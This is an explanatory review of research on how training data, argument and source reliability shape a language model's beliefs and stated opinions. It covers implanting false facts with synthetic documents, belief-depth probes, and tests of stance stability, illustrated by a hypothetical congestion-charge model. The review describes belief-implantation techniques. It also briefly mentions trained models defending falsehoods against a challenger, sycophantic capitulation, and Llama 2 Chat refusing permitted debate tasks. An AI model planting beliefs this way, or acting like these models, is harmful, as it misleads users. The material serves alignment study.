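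Belief depth measures how far a claim trained into a model behaves like something the model learned in ordinary pretraining. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model uses the claim in other tasks, whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument, and whether the model represents it internally like ordinary knowledge. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, on one false claim at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

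Some of the 24 facts were invented events from just before or after the end of the model's training data, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible contradicted basic knowledge. For comparison, the researchers also tried to instil each fact with the best of 20 persuasive prompts written by another model, and with AlphaEdit, which rewrites selected parameters directly.

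### Using the position in other tasks

One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model used it, Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks that depend on baking temperature, without mentioning the claim. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. A judge model decided whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers discarded responses too ambiguous to classify.

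The trained and prompted models used most of the false facts in these tasks, although the trained models were less likely to use facts that contradicted basic knowledge. The models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use the false facts. In one published example, which comes close to a policy opinion, the false fact was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence, and the question was whether a finance degree should include more psychology. The trained model recommended the psychology courses and cited the invented research. The edited model set out arguments for both sides and suggested a compromise.

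Another example shows why a final figure can be hard to interpret. The models estimated tuition revenue from courses that combine psychology and finance. The trained model's estimate was $66 million, the prompted model's was $23 million and the edited model's was about $23.4 million. The last two were almost the same, even though the prompted model's reasoning included the false fact and the edited model's did not.

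The researcher can adapt this test by asking her model for three things:

- A recommendation: "Which three measures would do most to reduce traffic in the city centre?"
- A budget: a five-year transport plan, with sources of income.
- A summary: 100 words on a consultation report that makes six points for the charge and six against.

If the model's support for the charge guides its other answers, the charge should appear among the recommendations. The budget might include revenue from the charge, which would be £40 million a year if 20,000 drivers each paid £8 on 250 days. The summary might keep more of the points in favour of the charge.

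These results follow less directly from an opinion than oven wear does from temperature. Someone can support the charge and still want better buses first, and a fair-minded supporter would write a balanced summary. Bias in the summary is therefore evidence that the stance affects other answers, but its absence doesn't suggest that the stance is shallow.

Comparing the mixed arm with the one-sided arms avoids having to decide what a supporter would write. Suppose the favourable arm answers "for" 95 percent of the time, the hostile arm 35 percent and the mixed arm 80 percent. The mixed arm is then three-quarters of the way from the hostile arm to the favourable one. Suppose also that the favourable arm's budgets include revenue from the charge 70 percent of the time, the hostile arm's 20 percent and the mixed arm's 30 percent. On this measure the mixed arm is only a fifth of the way, so its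 support for the charge shows much more clearly in direct answers than in budgets.

Changing one position can also alter answers that should stay the same. Cao and colleagues tested whether changing a model's account of one of a politician's opinions affected its account of the others. Before editing, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.73 out of 2 for stating these other opinions correctly and giving evidence. After the edit that produced the 61 percent result above, it averaged 0.04. The researcher testing the congestion-charge model should therefore include some unrelated budget questions. If the model also starts recommending fees for libraries and parks, it may have learned to approve of charging people in general.

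### Self-scrutiny and debate

To test whether the false facts could withstand scrutiny, Slocum and colleagues told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also gave it a text based on a false fact and asked what was wrong with the text. In a third test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false fact over four turns, pointing out the contradictions it caused.

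The models that had only been given a persuasive prompt often abandoned the fact under this pressure. The trained models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade Claude that it was mistaken. The facts they abandoned were mainly ones that contradicted basic knowledge. The researchers also instructed a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It answered direct questions as expected but did poorly when they asked it to scrutinise its own reasoning, so direct questions alone would not have distinguished pretence from a deeper change.

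One of the false claims that failed under scrutiny was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Gravity actually weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the force, not an eighth as the false law predicts. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems and to estimate how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to critique a text that stated the law, it correctly said the law was false.

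The gravity model would have passed a test based on physics problems and failed one based on critiques. Training had evidently not erased the correct law, and the task determined which of the two laws the model used. A congestion-charge model could also recommend the charge in a transport plan but reject it when asked to assess a favourable article, so the researcher needs to test the model on both kinds of task.

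Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in text before answering, on six false facts and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens had a negligible effect on how often the model endorsed the false facts. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they have learned.

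These tests need some changes for opinions. Because there is no correct answer to return to, asking a model to set aside the 1,000 articles and reason from first principles may bring back whatever lean it had before training. The researcher can check this against her original measurements. Asking for a critique of a favourable article is also less informative, since a sincere supporter can find weaknesses in it. She should ask for the critique first and then for the model's overall verdict. She should also keep ambiguous replies, because hedging is one of the outcomes she wants to detect.

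Finally, she should avoid telling the model to win the debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) notes that debaters face a tension between staying faithful to their earlier stance and being persuasive.

### Reading internal representations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Slocum and colleagues used 200 general-knowledge questions to train a probe to separate true statements from false ones, then applied it to statements about each implanted fact. They counted a fact as successfully implanted if the probe classified the false version as true and the real version as false.

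Models trained on synthetic documents passed a standard truth probe for most facts, except the least plausible ones. Models given persuasive prompts also passed, even though they often gave up their claims when challenged. Passing the probe is therefore weak evidence that a model holds a belief deeply.

In a harder test, researchers trained 20 false facts and 20 true facts into the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 facts that had not been part of this training. The researchers trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated shortly before.

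The model may believe a fact even if a probe can detect it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the researchers suspect that the probe detected this difference.

There is no obvious equivalent of a truth probe for opinions. The researcher could train a probe to separate statements the model reliably endorses from ones it reliably rejects, on topics unrelated to transport, and then apply it to "the city should introduce a congestion charge". But the probe might respond to how conventional or left-wing a statement sounds. Slocum and colleagues found that their harder probe relied partly on features associated with "normalness", including cultural conservatism. The researcher would have to politically balance the statements used to train the probe, and run it on the model both before and after the model's training.

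### How far arguments move stated opinions

*MillStone* measures how arguments in the prompt change a model's stance on matters of opinion rather than fact. It covers 107 contested issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, with about 1,000 human-written arguments. Models from 2024 and 2025 answered with no arguments in the prompt, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each side.

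When given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97 percent of the time when given only arguments against it. When given three arguments on one side and one on the other, it sided with the three in 93 percent of answers if they were for removal, but in only 59 percent if they were against it.

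Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single opposing argument moved their answers by more than 50 percentage points. For example, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, an American health-insurance law, in every trial when the prompt contained only arguments against it. Adding one argument in favour cut opposition to 6.7 percent.

Some opinions didn't change, or shifted in the opposite direction from the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B became 12 points more supportive of banning TikTok after being given only arguments against a ban. Claude Opus 4 refused to state a position on gun control 83 percent of the time, but stopped refusing when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. The arguments may have made the model more willing to answer without persuading it.

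*MillStone* combines these shifts into an open-mindedness score from 0 to 100. The score counts a shift only if the model's most common answer changes sides. A change has a weight of 3 under balanced arguments, 2 when one side has a three-to-one advantage, and 1 under one-sided arguments. The weights add up to 9 because the last two arrangements can each favour either side and so count twice.

On the ten most disputed issues, Grok 3 scored highest with 10.6, and the median was 7.6. Even a model that starts out entirely "pro" and always follows the more numerous arguments can reach only 33 ((2 + 1)/9 as a percentage). The score also gives the most weight to changes under balanced arguments, when neither side has more arguments to justify a change, so a high score doesn't show that a model weighs arguments well.

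In *PReSS*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) tested 12 mostly older models on 19 economic statements from the Political Compass, an online political quiz. Each model responded first to a statement alone, in free text, then to the statement with a supporting argument and, separately, to the opposite statement with an argument for that side. DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote these arguments as rhetorical questions. For the congestion charge, the opposing version might be: "The city should not introduce a congestion charge. Is it fair to make a nurse pay £8 to reach her night shift?" A stance counted as stable if it stayed the same in all three conditions.

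Models with an overall left-wing lean had stable stances on 48 percent of the statements, and those with a right-wing lean on 58 percent. But the hostile prompt reverses the statement as well as adding an argument, so a model that agrees with whatever it reads would fail even if the argument had no effect. Adding a condition that reverses the statement without an argument would separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the reversal.

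The researchers also sampled 20 answers to each statement without arguments and measured how much their meaning varied. In ten models, they tested how well this variation distinguished unstable from stable stances. Depending on the model, answers varied more for a randomly chosen unstable stance than for a randomly chosen stable one 54 to 78 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For some of the models this is barely better than chance, though the paper calls it a strong correlation.

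Stability also helped predict the effects of further training. When Kabir and colleagues fine-tuned three models towards right-wing preferences, unstable stances became stable right-wing ones about 60 percent of the time, while stable left-wing stances changed this way much less often. Llama 2 7B still reversed completely on 6 of the 19 statements, taking opposite stable stances across the tests. The congestion-charge researcher could run this test before training to see which of her 40 propositions the articles are most likely to move.

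### Keeping a position and giving reasons for it

A yes-or-no measure of persistence treats a model that repeats "I support the charge" in the same way as one that explains why. Cao and colleagues use four categories instead. They challenge the edited model with a question such as why it claims that Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy when her support for them is well documented, and a judge model classifies the reply. Adapted to the congestion charge, the categories are:

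| Model's reply to the challenge | Score |
|---|---|
| It withdraws its support for the charge | 0 |
| It still supports the charge but gives no evidence | 1 |
| It still supports the charge, but its evidence is unsourced or points the other way | 1 |
| It still supports the charge and gives sourced evidence that fits | 2 |

As with rating scales, very different sets of replies can have the same average, so the researcher should also report the share of replies in each category. The judge does not assess whether the evidence is accurate, and the edited models invented much of the evidence they cited. For the congestion charge, the researcher could check quoted traffic figures against the training articles.

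Cao and colleagues used 2,178 recorded opinions from 261 public figures in their tests. The standard edits changed the stated opinion but rarely produced suitable evidence, so they asked each edited model for evidence, then edited the original opinion again with this evidence attached. For one method on Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average score on direct questions from 1.00 to 1.90, but persistence under challenge only from 0.48 to 0.67. With another method on the same model, persistence rose from 0.91 to 1.21. On Mistral 7B, persistence barely changed with either method.

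Repeated challenges weakened these opinions further. In a three-turn test with 200 examples, the two improved methods gave Llama 3.1 8B average scores of 1.71 and 1.92 on the first question. Both scores fell to 0 by the third turn, which only rephrased the previous challenge. Mistral 7B's scores ended at 0.57 and 0.51. The researchers suggest that the edits were fitted to single questions, and that sycophancy may have added to the decline. In this test, a persuasive answer to one question was weak evidence that the model would hold its position through a conversation.

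### When giving way is reasonable

High persistence in these experiments measures how firmly training fixed a claim in the model, not how well the model reasons. Counting a change of mind as a failure seems odd, because changing one's mind in response to a good argument is usually a virtue. It seems especially odd in these factual tests, where the challenger is right. Claude was correct that cakes bake at 350°F, and the user was correct about the politician, so a model that gave way had moved towards the truth.

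Neither side of the congestion charge debate is correct in this sense, but some arguments are better than others. *MillStone* takes no position on how open-minded models should be, since users will disagree about which arguments should persuade a model. But it warns that if a model follows whatever its sources argue, anyone who controls those sources can steer its answers.

*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a standard that doesn't depend on who is right. On average, a model should not change its stance under challenge more often when it is confident than when it is unsure. If the congestion-charge model answers "for" 95 times in 100 but is evenly split on higher parking fees, a challenge should change its stance on parking fees more often. The standard allows some models to change their stance less often than others, but it doesn't test whether they can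 distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

For that, the researcher has to vary the quality of the challenge. She might repeat the question without any challenge, express bare disagreement, offer a weak argument, and offer a strong one. The weak and strong arguments should have the same length and tone, and people on both sides of the debate should rate them beforehand. Suppose she gets these results from two models that initially support the charge:

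| Challenge | Model A changes sides | Model B changes sides |
|---|---|---|
| None, the question is repeated | 5% | 5% |
| "I disagree" | 8% | 60% |
| Weak argument | 10% | 62% |
| Strong argument | 55% | 65% |

Model A changes sides 45 percentage points more often for a strong argument than for a weak one, while Model B's difference is only 3 points. Disagreement without any argument accounts for most of Model B's changes. A test with only strong arguments would make the two models look similar. Neither *MillStone* nor Kabir and colleagues graded the quality of their arguments in this way, so their results can't be used to distinguish these two kinds of model.

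The researcher should also distinguish new arguments from ones that appeared in training. If the 300 hostile articles repeatedly included the argument that the charge was unfair to night workers, the model was already trained on that argument and still answers "for". Dropping its support when a user repeats the argument is harder to defend than dropping it when a user raises a new one, such as that the city's buses have no room for more passengers.

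She can then give the model a strong argument for the charge followed by a strong one against it, and reverse the order in another conversation. A model that weighs the arguments should reach roughly the same verdict in both conversations. If its verdict always matches the last argument it read, its changes of position are no more reasonable than Model B's.

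## Which side wins when training texts conflict

If the training texts are split evenly between two sides, frequency matching predicts a tie. Models often end up close to one, but the style of the texts, the track record of their sources and the order of training can favour one side. Nearly all the evidence comes from conflicting facts, such as two birthdays for the same invented person. Training on 500 articles for the congestion charge and 500 against it might have similar effects, but the results for opinions could differ.

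### Newspapers against novels

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether writing style affects which of two conflicting facts a model learns. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, so the results are dated. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two incompatible life stories, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, degree subjects and employers. The first story appeared in five texts in one style, and the second in five texts in another. For example, Olivia Hamilton might be born in Nanjing in 2012 in the newspaper-style texts and in Paris in 1803 in the novel-style ones.

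After training the model, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two short sentences in each pair, one for each version of a fact. The preference score for style A over style B is the percentage of pairs in which A's sentence had the higher probability. A model that only matched frequencies would score about 50, because each version appeared five times.

| Style A | Style B | Score for A, all five attributes | Score for A without birth dates |
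|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | Novels | 63.9% | 59.9% |
| Scientific reports | Novels | 61.8% | 58.4% |
| Newspapers | Social media | 60.7% | 56.5% |
| Scientific reports | Social media | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| Newspapers | Scientific reports | 50.3% | 50.9% |
| Social media | Novels | 50.2% | 49.5% |

When training texts conflicted, models' answers matched the text in a formal style more often than the one in a casual style. The two formal styles tied. Much of the formal styles' advantage comes from questions about birth dates, where answers matched the newspaper version over the novel version 80 percent of the time.

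A score of 60 means that the model favoured the newspapers' version of about 60 out of every 100 facts and the other version of about 40. It might take Olivia's birthday from the newspapers and her university from social media, rather than follow one source throughout. The score also doesn't measure how strongly the model favours a version, because a probability barely higher than its rival counts as much as one a hundred times higher. If opinions behaved the same way, a model trained on 40 propositions, with newspapers on one side of each and social media on the other, would side with the newspapers on about 24 and with social media on about 16.

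One possible explanation is that the model favours texts that resemble the test sentence. To check this, Li and colleagues rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, and newspapers still beat novels, with an average score of 64.8. The new wording hardly changed the average, but it changed the scores for individual attributes a lot. The newspapers' score fell from 80 to 57 on birth dates and rose from 64 to 84 on degree subjects.

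Another explanation is that formal texts are easier to learn from. When the researchers trained the model on one style at a time, with no conflicting texts, it learned facts faster from newspaper-style and scientific texts and answered more questions about them correctly at the end. Newspaper-style texts may therefore win conflicts partly because they state facts more clearly. If articles favouring the congestion charge are crisp and hostile ones ramble, the model could adopt the favourable view without learning which kind of writer to trust.

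The preference for newspapers over social media also appeared in Pythia 6.9B, with a score of 77.3, and in two Chinese-language models tested on Chinese texts, with scores of 57.2 and 60.1. The preference grew with model size among the Pythia models. All of these models are small by current standards, and they differ too much to support a prediction about a frontier model.

### Sources that agree with the other texts

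Li and colleagues suspected that the preference came from pretraining. Newspapers probably agree with other texts more often than novels do, so a model can predict text better by giving more weight to what newspapers report. They couldn't rerun pretraining to check this, so they invented new sources and controlled how often each one agreed with the rest of the data.

Some texts now began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from group A or group B. The researchers divided the invented people into two sets:

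- For people in the evidence set, one newspaper from each group gave conflicting facts. Further texts without a source supported one version or the other, for example nine supporting A and one supporting B.
- For people in the test set, one newspaper from each group gave conflicting facts, and no other texts supported either version.

When the additional texts supported A and B equally, the model showed almost no preference on the test set. The more the texts in the evidence set supported A, the more often the model favoured A's version in the test set. It had learned that A's newspapers usually agreed with the majority, and it applied this to people for whom neither version had a majority. When nine texts supported A for every one that supported B, the preference grew until about the tenth pass through the data.

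The model could also learn a less obvious cue. In another version, every text cited the same newspaper, and only the volume number, below or above 1,000, separated the groups. The model still came to prefer the group with more support.

The researchers also changed the preference for newspapers over novels. Adding equal support for both styles brought the score close to 50, and giving novels nine times as much support reversed the preference. This fits the pretraining explanation, but it shows only that fine-tuning can produce and remove such preferences.

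In a conflicting-stance evaluation, a source's record on other propositions can influence the result. Suppose outlet A takes the majority side on parking fees, rent control and 37 other propositions. Even if the articles on a congestion charge are evenly split, the model may favour whichever side outlet A takes. Randomly assigning outlets to sides for each proposition prevents this.

The analogy with opinions has a weakness. When several independent texts give the same birthday, their agreement is some evidence that the birthday is correct, but agreement about road pricing may only show that a view is popular. If models treat both kinds of agreement alike, they will give extra weight to outlets with popular opinions, and minority views will have less influence than their share of the articles suggests. Li and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

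### Scattered errors and consistent ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a 2026 preprint, Konstantin Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one dataset, while in the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

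Researchers usually test a model trained on both correct and wrong solutions by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this pairwise scoring can reward a model for matching the frequencies in its training data. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are correct and half contain one of N possible errors, but it can't predict which error will appear. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N. With 12 possible errors, about the average in his data, each wrong solution gets roughly 4 percent. The correct solution wins every comparison, even though the model gives correct and incorrect solutions the same total probability.

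His alternative is to add up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions:

summed share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrong_N)].

For the model just described, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + N × 0.5/N), or 50 percent for any N. A result above 50 percent therefore indicates a preference that splitting the wrong answers can't explain.

The choice of score made a large difference for the 86-million-parameter model trained on random errors:

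| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct solution's share against all possible wrong solutions | 59.0% |
| Correct solution's share against the one wrong solution in the training data | 77.6% |
| Share of problems on which the correct solution beat that wrong solution | 87.4% |

The pairwise measures put the preference at 28 and 37 points above 50 percent instead of 9, exaggerating it three- to fourfold. In smaller models, they showed a strong preference for the correct solution even though its summed share was below 50 percent. Part of that shortfall arises because small models give some probability to solutions that never appeared in training. When Krestnikov checked this with a related dataset that contained no errors, the correct solution's share was 99.7 percent in the largest of these models and only 64.1 percent in the smallest.

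The preference disappeared when the errors followed a consistent false rule. The correct solution's share was 48.8 percent at 86 million parameters, and 49.3 percent on problems where both solutions had the same length. In models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the share stayed between 49 and 51 percent with a consistent rule and between 54 and 57 percent with random errors. The exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. With that rule, the correct solution's share was 55.6 percent. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

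A follow-up experiment suggests that the predictability of the wrong answers matters. When one digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, the correct solution's share fell to between 43 and 45 percent. The model may have become less certain of the correct solution rather than come to favour the false answers. The correct solution still had a higher probability than the wrong answer selected by the digit.

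The mixing ratio affected the results for both kinds of error. When 60 percent of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, the model favoured the false version in 72 percent of pairs, and at 80 percent it did so in 90 percent of pairs. These figures are shares of problems, not the probability the model gave the false version. Wrong solutions that outnumber correct ones have less effect when their errors are unrelated. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one kept 36 percent of the probability, well above the 20 percent expected from frequency matching.

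Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version of the paper:

- Models prefer the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe.
- Consistent errors push the preference for correct answers below chance.
- The preference for correct answers appears in models of every size.

Krestnikov's main evidence for the first claim was that pair accuracy rose from 47 to 79 percent when he used two false rules instead of one. The summed share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent, so the increase came from dividing the wrong answers between two forms. The paper's title still refers to compression, but he now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not an established cause.

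Within each side of the congestion-charge debate, the arguments support one another, so they resemble the consistent false rule. This result therefore gives no reason to expect training to filter out the hostile articles.

The scoring problem can easily arise with opinions too. Suppose 500 articles support the charge and 500 oppose it, with 100 each favoring a tram line, more buses, higher parking fees, a ring road and no change. A model that matches these frequencies gives the charge 50 percent and each alternative 10 percent. If the researcher asks it to choose between the charge and the tram line, it chooses the charge 83 percent of the time. She might conclude that the model supports the charge, even though half its answers oppose it. She should add up the probabilities of all five alternatives or ask about the charge alone.

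The objection does not affect the main experiment by Li and colleagues. Each of their facts had exactly two versions, with five texts each, so neither side's probability was split among several answers. Similar styles also tied, which suggests that the score has no built-in bias. A smaller concern from Krestnikov's work is that shorter answers tend to get higher probabilities, but this would affect the style comparison only if one style's facts were systematically shorter than the other's.

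Pham and colleagues also used two versions of each fact. When the model trained on contradictions gave the second version, they replaced its activations in one late layer with those from the copy that had learned only the first. With the best choice of layer, the answer switched to the first version in 21 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model. For contradictions about real-world subjects, the range was 14 to 43 percent. Because the replacement activations came from a model that knew the first version, these switches don't prove that the model trained on contradictions had stored it, but they do show that a small change late in the computation can change which version the model gives.

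### Reliable sources and famous ones

Li and colleagues found that a model can learn to favour sources that agree with the other texts. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied a related effect in Pythia 2.8B (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2023). They replaced famous people's names with random aliases and trained the model in two stages.

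In the first stage, the model was trained on short definitions, such as one linking the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, so the answer to a question about xyz's occupation was "queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched, so if one identified an alias as Socrates, the answers about that alias described someone else.

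In the second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, then asked it about those aliases. The model used definitions with the reliable tag more often than those with the unreliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the tag affected how it used the definitions, not how well it memorised them.

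The effect of the source tags depended on how often each tag's definitions were true. When each tag's definitions were true half of the time, the tags made no difference. When one tag's definitions were true 95 percent of the time and the other's were false 95 percent of the time, the model relied more on false definitions from the reliable source than on true definitions from the unreliable one.

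The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one. When the researchers asked the model directly whom an alias referred to, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, and the pattern reversed when they combined both stages.

Slocum and colleagues cite this work as a reason for testing whether credible-looking documents implant false facts more effectively. As an earlier section described, famous names made almost no difference, and consistency with the intended story and direct statements of the claim mattered much more than realism. The researchers compared these last three qualities by having Claude revise poor documents, which contained obvious placeholders such as "[Name Here]", aiming for a different one each time.

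These findings look contradictory, but the experiments tested different things:

| | Li and colleagues | Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between sources | Invented newspaper names | Random tags | Famous, invented or no people and institutions |
| Could the model learn from this training which source was reliable? | Yes, when other texts supported one source more often | Yes, from the questions and answers | No |
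| Did another source contradict the tested claim in this training? | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of the source | Grew with its agreement with other texts | Small but significant | None visible |

All the documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiment supported the same claim, so a famous name on one did not predict anything about the others. This resembles the condition in which Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags were right half of the time and had no effect. Famous institutions could still have benefited from a reputation learned in pretraining, but it apparently added little when thousands of documents agreed.

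The measurements may also explain some of the difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues detected a small effect by averaging over thousands of aliases. Slocum and colleagues used far fewer facts and implanted each one with many documents, so they could have missed a small benefit from credible names.

The researcher can separate the effect of an outlet's reputation from that of its record of agreeing with other articles by varying the two independently. She gives outlet A the name of a well-known newspaper and outlet B a bland invented name. In one version of the dataset, A agrees with nine-tenths of the other articles on 39 propositions and B agrees with one-tenth. In the other version, she reverses these records. On the fortieth proposition, the congestion charge, A and B publish equal numbers of articles on opposite sides. The name matters more if the model follows A in both versions,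 and the record matters more if the model follows whichever outlet usually agrees with the other articles. She also has to switch the outlets' sides on the charge, so that she doesn't mistake a general lean towards road pricing for trust in an outlet.

### The order of training

Shuffling the training texts gives each side the same chance of influencing the final model. If all the favourable articles come first and all the hostile ones last, the hostile side may have more influence because it is more recent. In the one-parameter toy model described earlier, the last block of articles almost erased the effect of the first.

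Experiments that implant false facts suggest that late, concentrated training can strongly affect real models too. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of documents for each false fact, far less text than a model processes in pretraining, and this was enough to override most of the corresponding true facts. But the documents repeated each false claim thousands of times, while the true fact may have appeared only occasionally in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of recency from that of repetition.

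Later training does not always erase what came before. The gravity model described earlier, for example, could still reject the false law in a critique. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on altered facts, such as Paris being the capital of Germany, using 400 facts for each of five relations, including capitals, authors and mothers. The new versions only partly overwrote the old ones, and the model recalled facts inconsistently. However, the original model had recalled only 30 percent of these facts correctly across all the test prompts, so in many cases there may have been little to overwrite.

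The strength of the earlier belief also matters, though two findings seem to conflict on how. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts more successfully when the model already considered them plausible. In *what happens when you train models on false facts*, an informal report on two small Llama 3 models, the ratings of statements related to the implanted fact changed most when they started near an extreme. Ratings that started close to false rose, and those that started close to true fell.

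The findings are compatible because one concerns the final level of belief and the other the size of the change. If belief in one statement rises from 5 to 40 percent and belief in another rises from 60 to 80 percent, the first changes more, but the model still considers it less likely. Statements near 0 or 100 percent also have more room to move towards the middle. The training blurred the models' distinction between true and false statements, which would produce some movement of this kind anyway. But unrelated statements showed no systematic trend, so blurring may not explain all of it. The researcher should report both the change in support for the charge and the level it reaches.

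Shuffling the articles later may not remove every trace of their original order. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a linear probe could recover when during training a model had learned a piece of information, and that this trace survived prolonged training on shuffled data. The paper doesn't settle whether models can use the trace without special training. If a researcher trains a model on each side in turn and then on both sides shuffled together, the first two stages may therefore still matter.

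A direct test needs at least three arms that use the same 500 favourable and 500 hostile articles, with one arm shuffled, one starting with the favourable articles and one starting with the hostile articles. Suppose support for the favourable position is 60 percent in the shuffled arm, 35 percent when the hostile articles come last and 85 percent when the favourable ones do. Coming last then adds about 25 points to either side's support. If the side that came first wins in both ordered arms, the early articles had the more lasting effect. Many training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, which weakens the effect of the last block of articles, so the test should keep the rate constant across both blocks.

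She can also test how easily the model changes back. Le-Cascarino's *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal* first inserts false claims and then tries to reverse them, following the same questions throughout. For the charge, she could train the model on favourable articles, then on hostile ones until support falls to 20 percent, and then count how many favourable articles it takes to restore the original level. If this takes far fewer articles than the first phase did, the model probably retained something from that phase even though its answers no longer showed it.

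### A balanced mixture of political texts

There appear to be no comparable tests on opinions. The closest is *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), which trained versions of GPT-4.1 on left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced economics data but did not vary the order of the two sides. The left-leaning data moved the model's answers to the left on most topics and the right-leaning data moved them to the right. The version trained on balanced data ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1.

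The paper's explanation is that economics data described as balanced can still carry right-leaning implications compared with the original model's views. GPT-4.1 may also have started on the left, as the older models in the IdeoINST experiments did on most topics, and an even mixture may have pulled it towards the centre. In that case, the right-leaning texts had no more influence than the left-leaning ones, and the shift is roughly what frequency matching would predict. Researchers could check by training a model that starts on the right on the same balanced data. It should move left if the mixture pulls models towards the centre, and further right if the texts push models right wherever they start.

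## When a model keeps both positions and chooses by context

A model can keep both positions if something in the text shows which one is coming. Suppose outlet A publishes all 700 favourable articles on the congestion charge and outlet B publishes all 300 hostile ones. As in the earlier two-outlet example, a model can lower its loss by using the outlets' names. Here, predicting "for" after A's name and "against" after B's reduces the loss almost to zero.

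Next-token training doesn't penalize a model for making both of these predictions, because both describe the articles correctly. When the model separates the positions by context, its answers agree within each context, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares answers across contexts.

### Instructions that name a side

An instruction such as "argue against the congestion charge" is a very strong cue because it states the stance outright. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, used such instructions to train small Llama models, now dated, on both sides of controversial topics. They collected 710 topics and kept 80 for testing.

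The DEBATunE method starts with one-sentence arguments for each side of a topic. Two chatbots debate each argument, one defending it and one attacking it, and the defender then writes a final statement. In training, the prompt includes the topic, the side and the argument, and the model learns to produce the statement. The best version used two rounds of debate and three arguments per side.

The researchers tested this by asking for one side of a held-out topic. GPT-4, which was not told the requested side, estimated how much of each response supported or opposed the topic. The scores below are the percentages of responses that kept to the requested side.

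| Model (7 billion parameters) | Asked to support | Asked to oppose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEBATunE | 95.8% | 97.9% | 96.9% |
| Same topics, statements written without debate | 94.6% | 81.3% | 87.9% |
| Vicuna, a general chatbot | 90.0% | 79.6% | 84.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.6% | 42.9% | 31.3% |

Llama 2 Chat did badly because it tended to refuse or take a safe middle position. People also checked 100 responses each from DEBATunE and Vicuna, and accepted 87 from DEBATunE and 40 from Vicuna. This exaggerates the difference because each set included every response that GPT-4 had marked as a failure. Judging by the scores, that was about 15 of the 100 responses for DEBATunE and 73 for Vicuna.

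These results show that a prompt can control the stance of a text. They don't show that the model has a position of its own, or even that it stored two positions on each topic, since the 80 test topics were not in the training data. The model had learned a general rule of arguing whichever side the prompt names. Vicuna already followed that rule most of the time without this training.

Suppose one model answers "for" 95 percent of the time when the prompt doesn't name a side, and another splits its answers evenly. Both could score 97 percent on this test. Training doesn't determine how a model answers such prompts either, because every DEBATunE training prompt named a side. To find out, the researcher has to ask the question without naming one.

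### Adopting a position or imitating it

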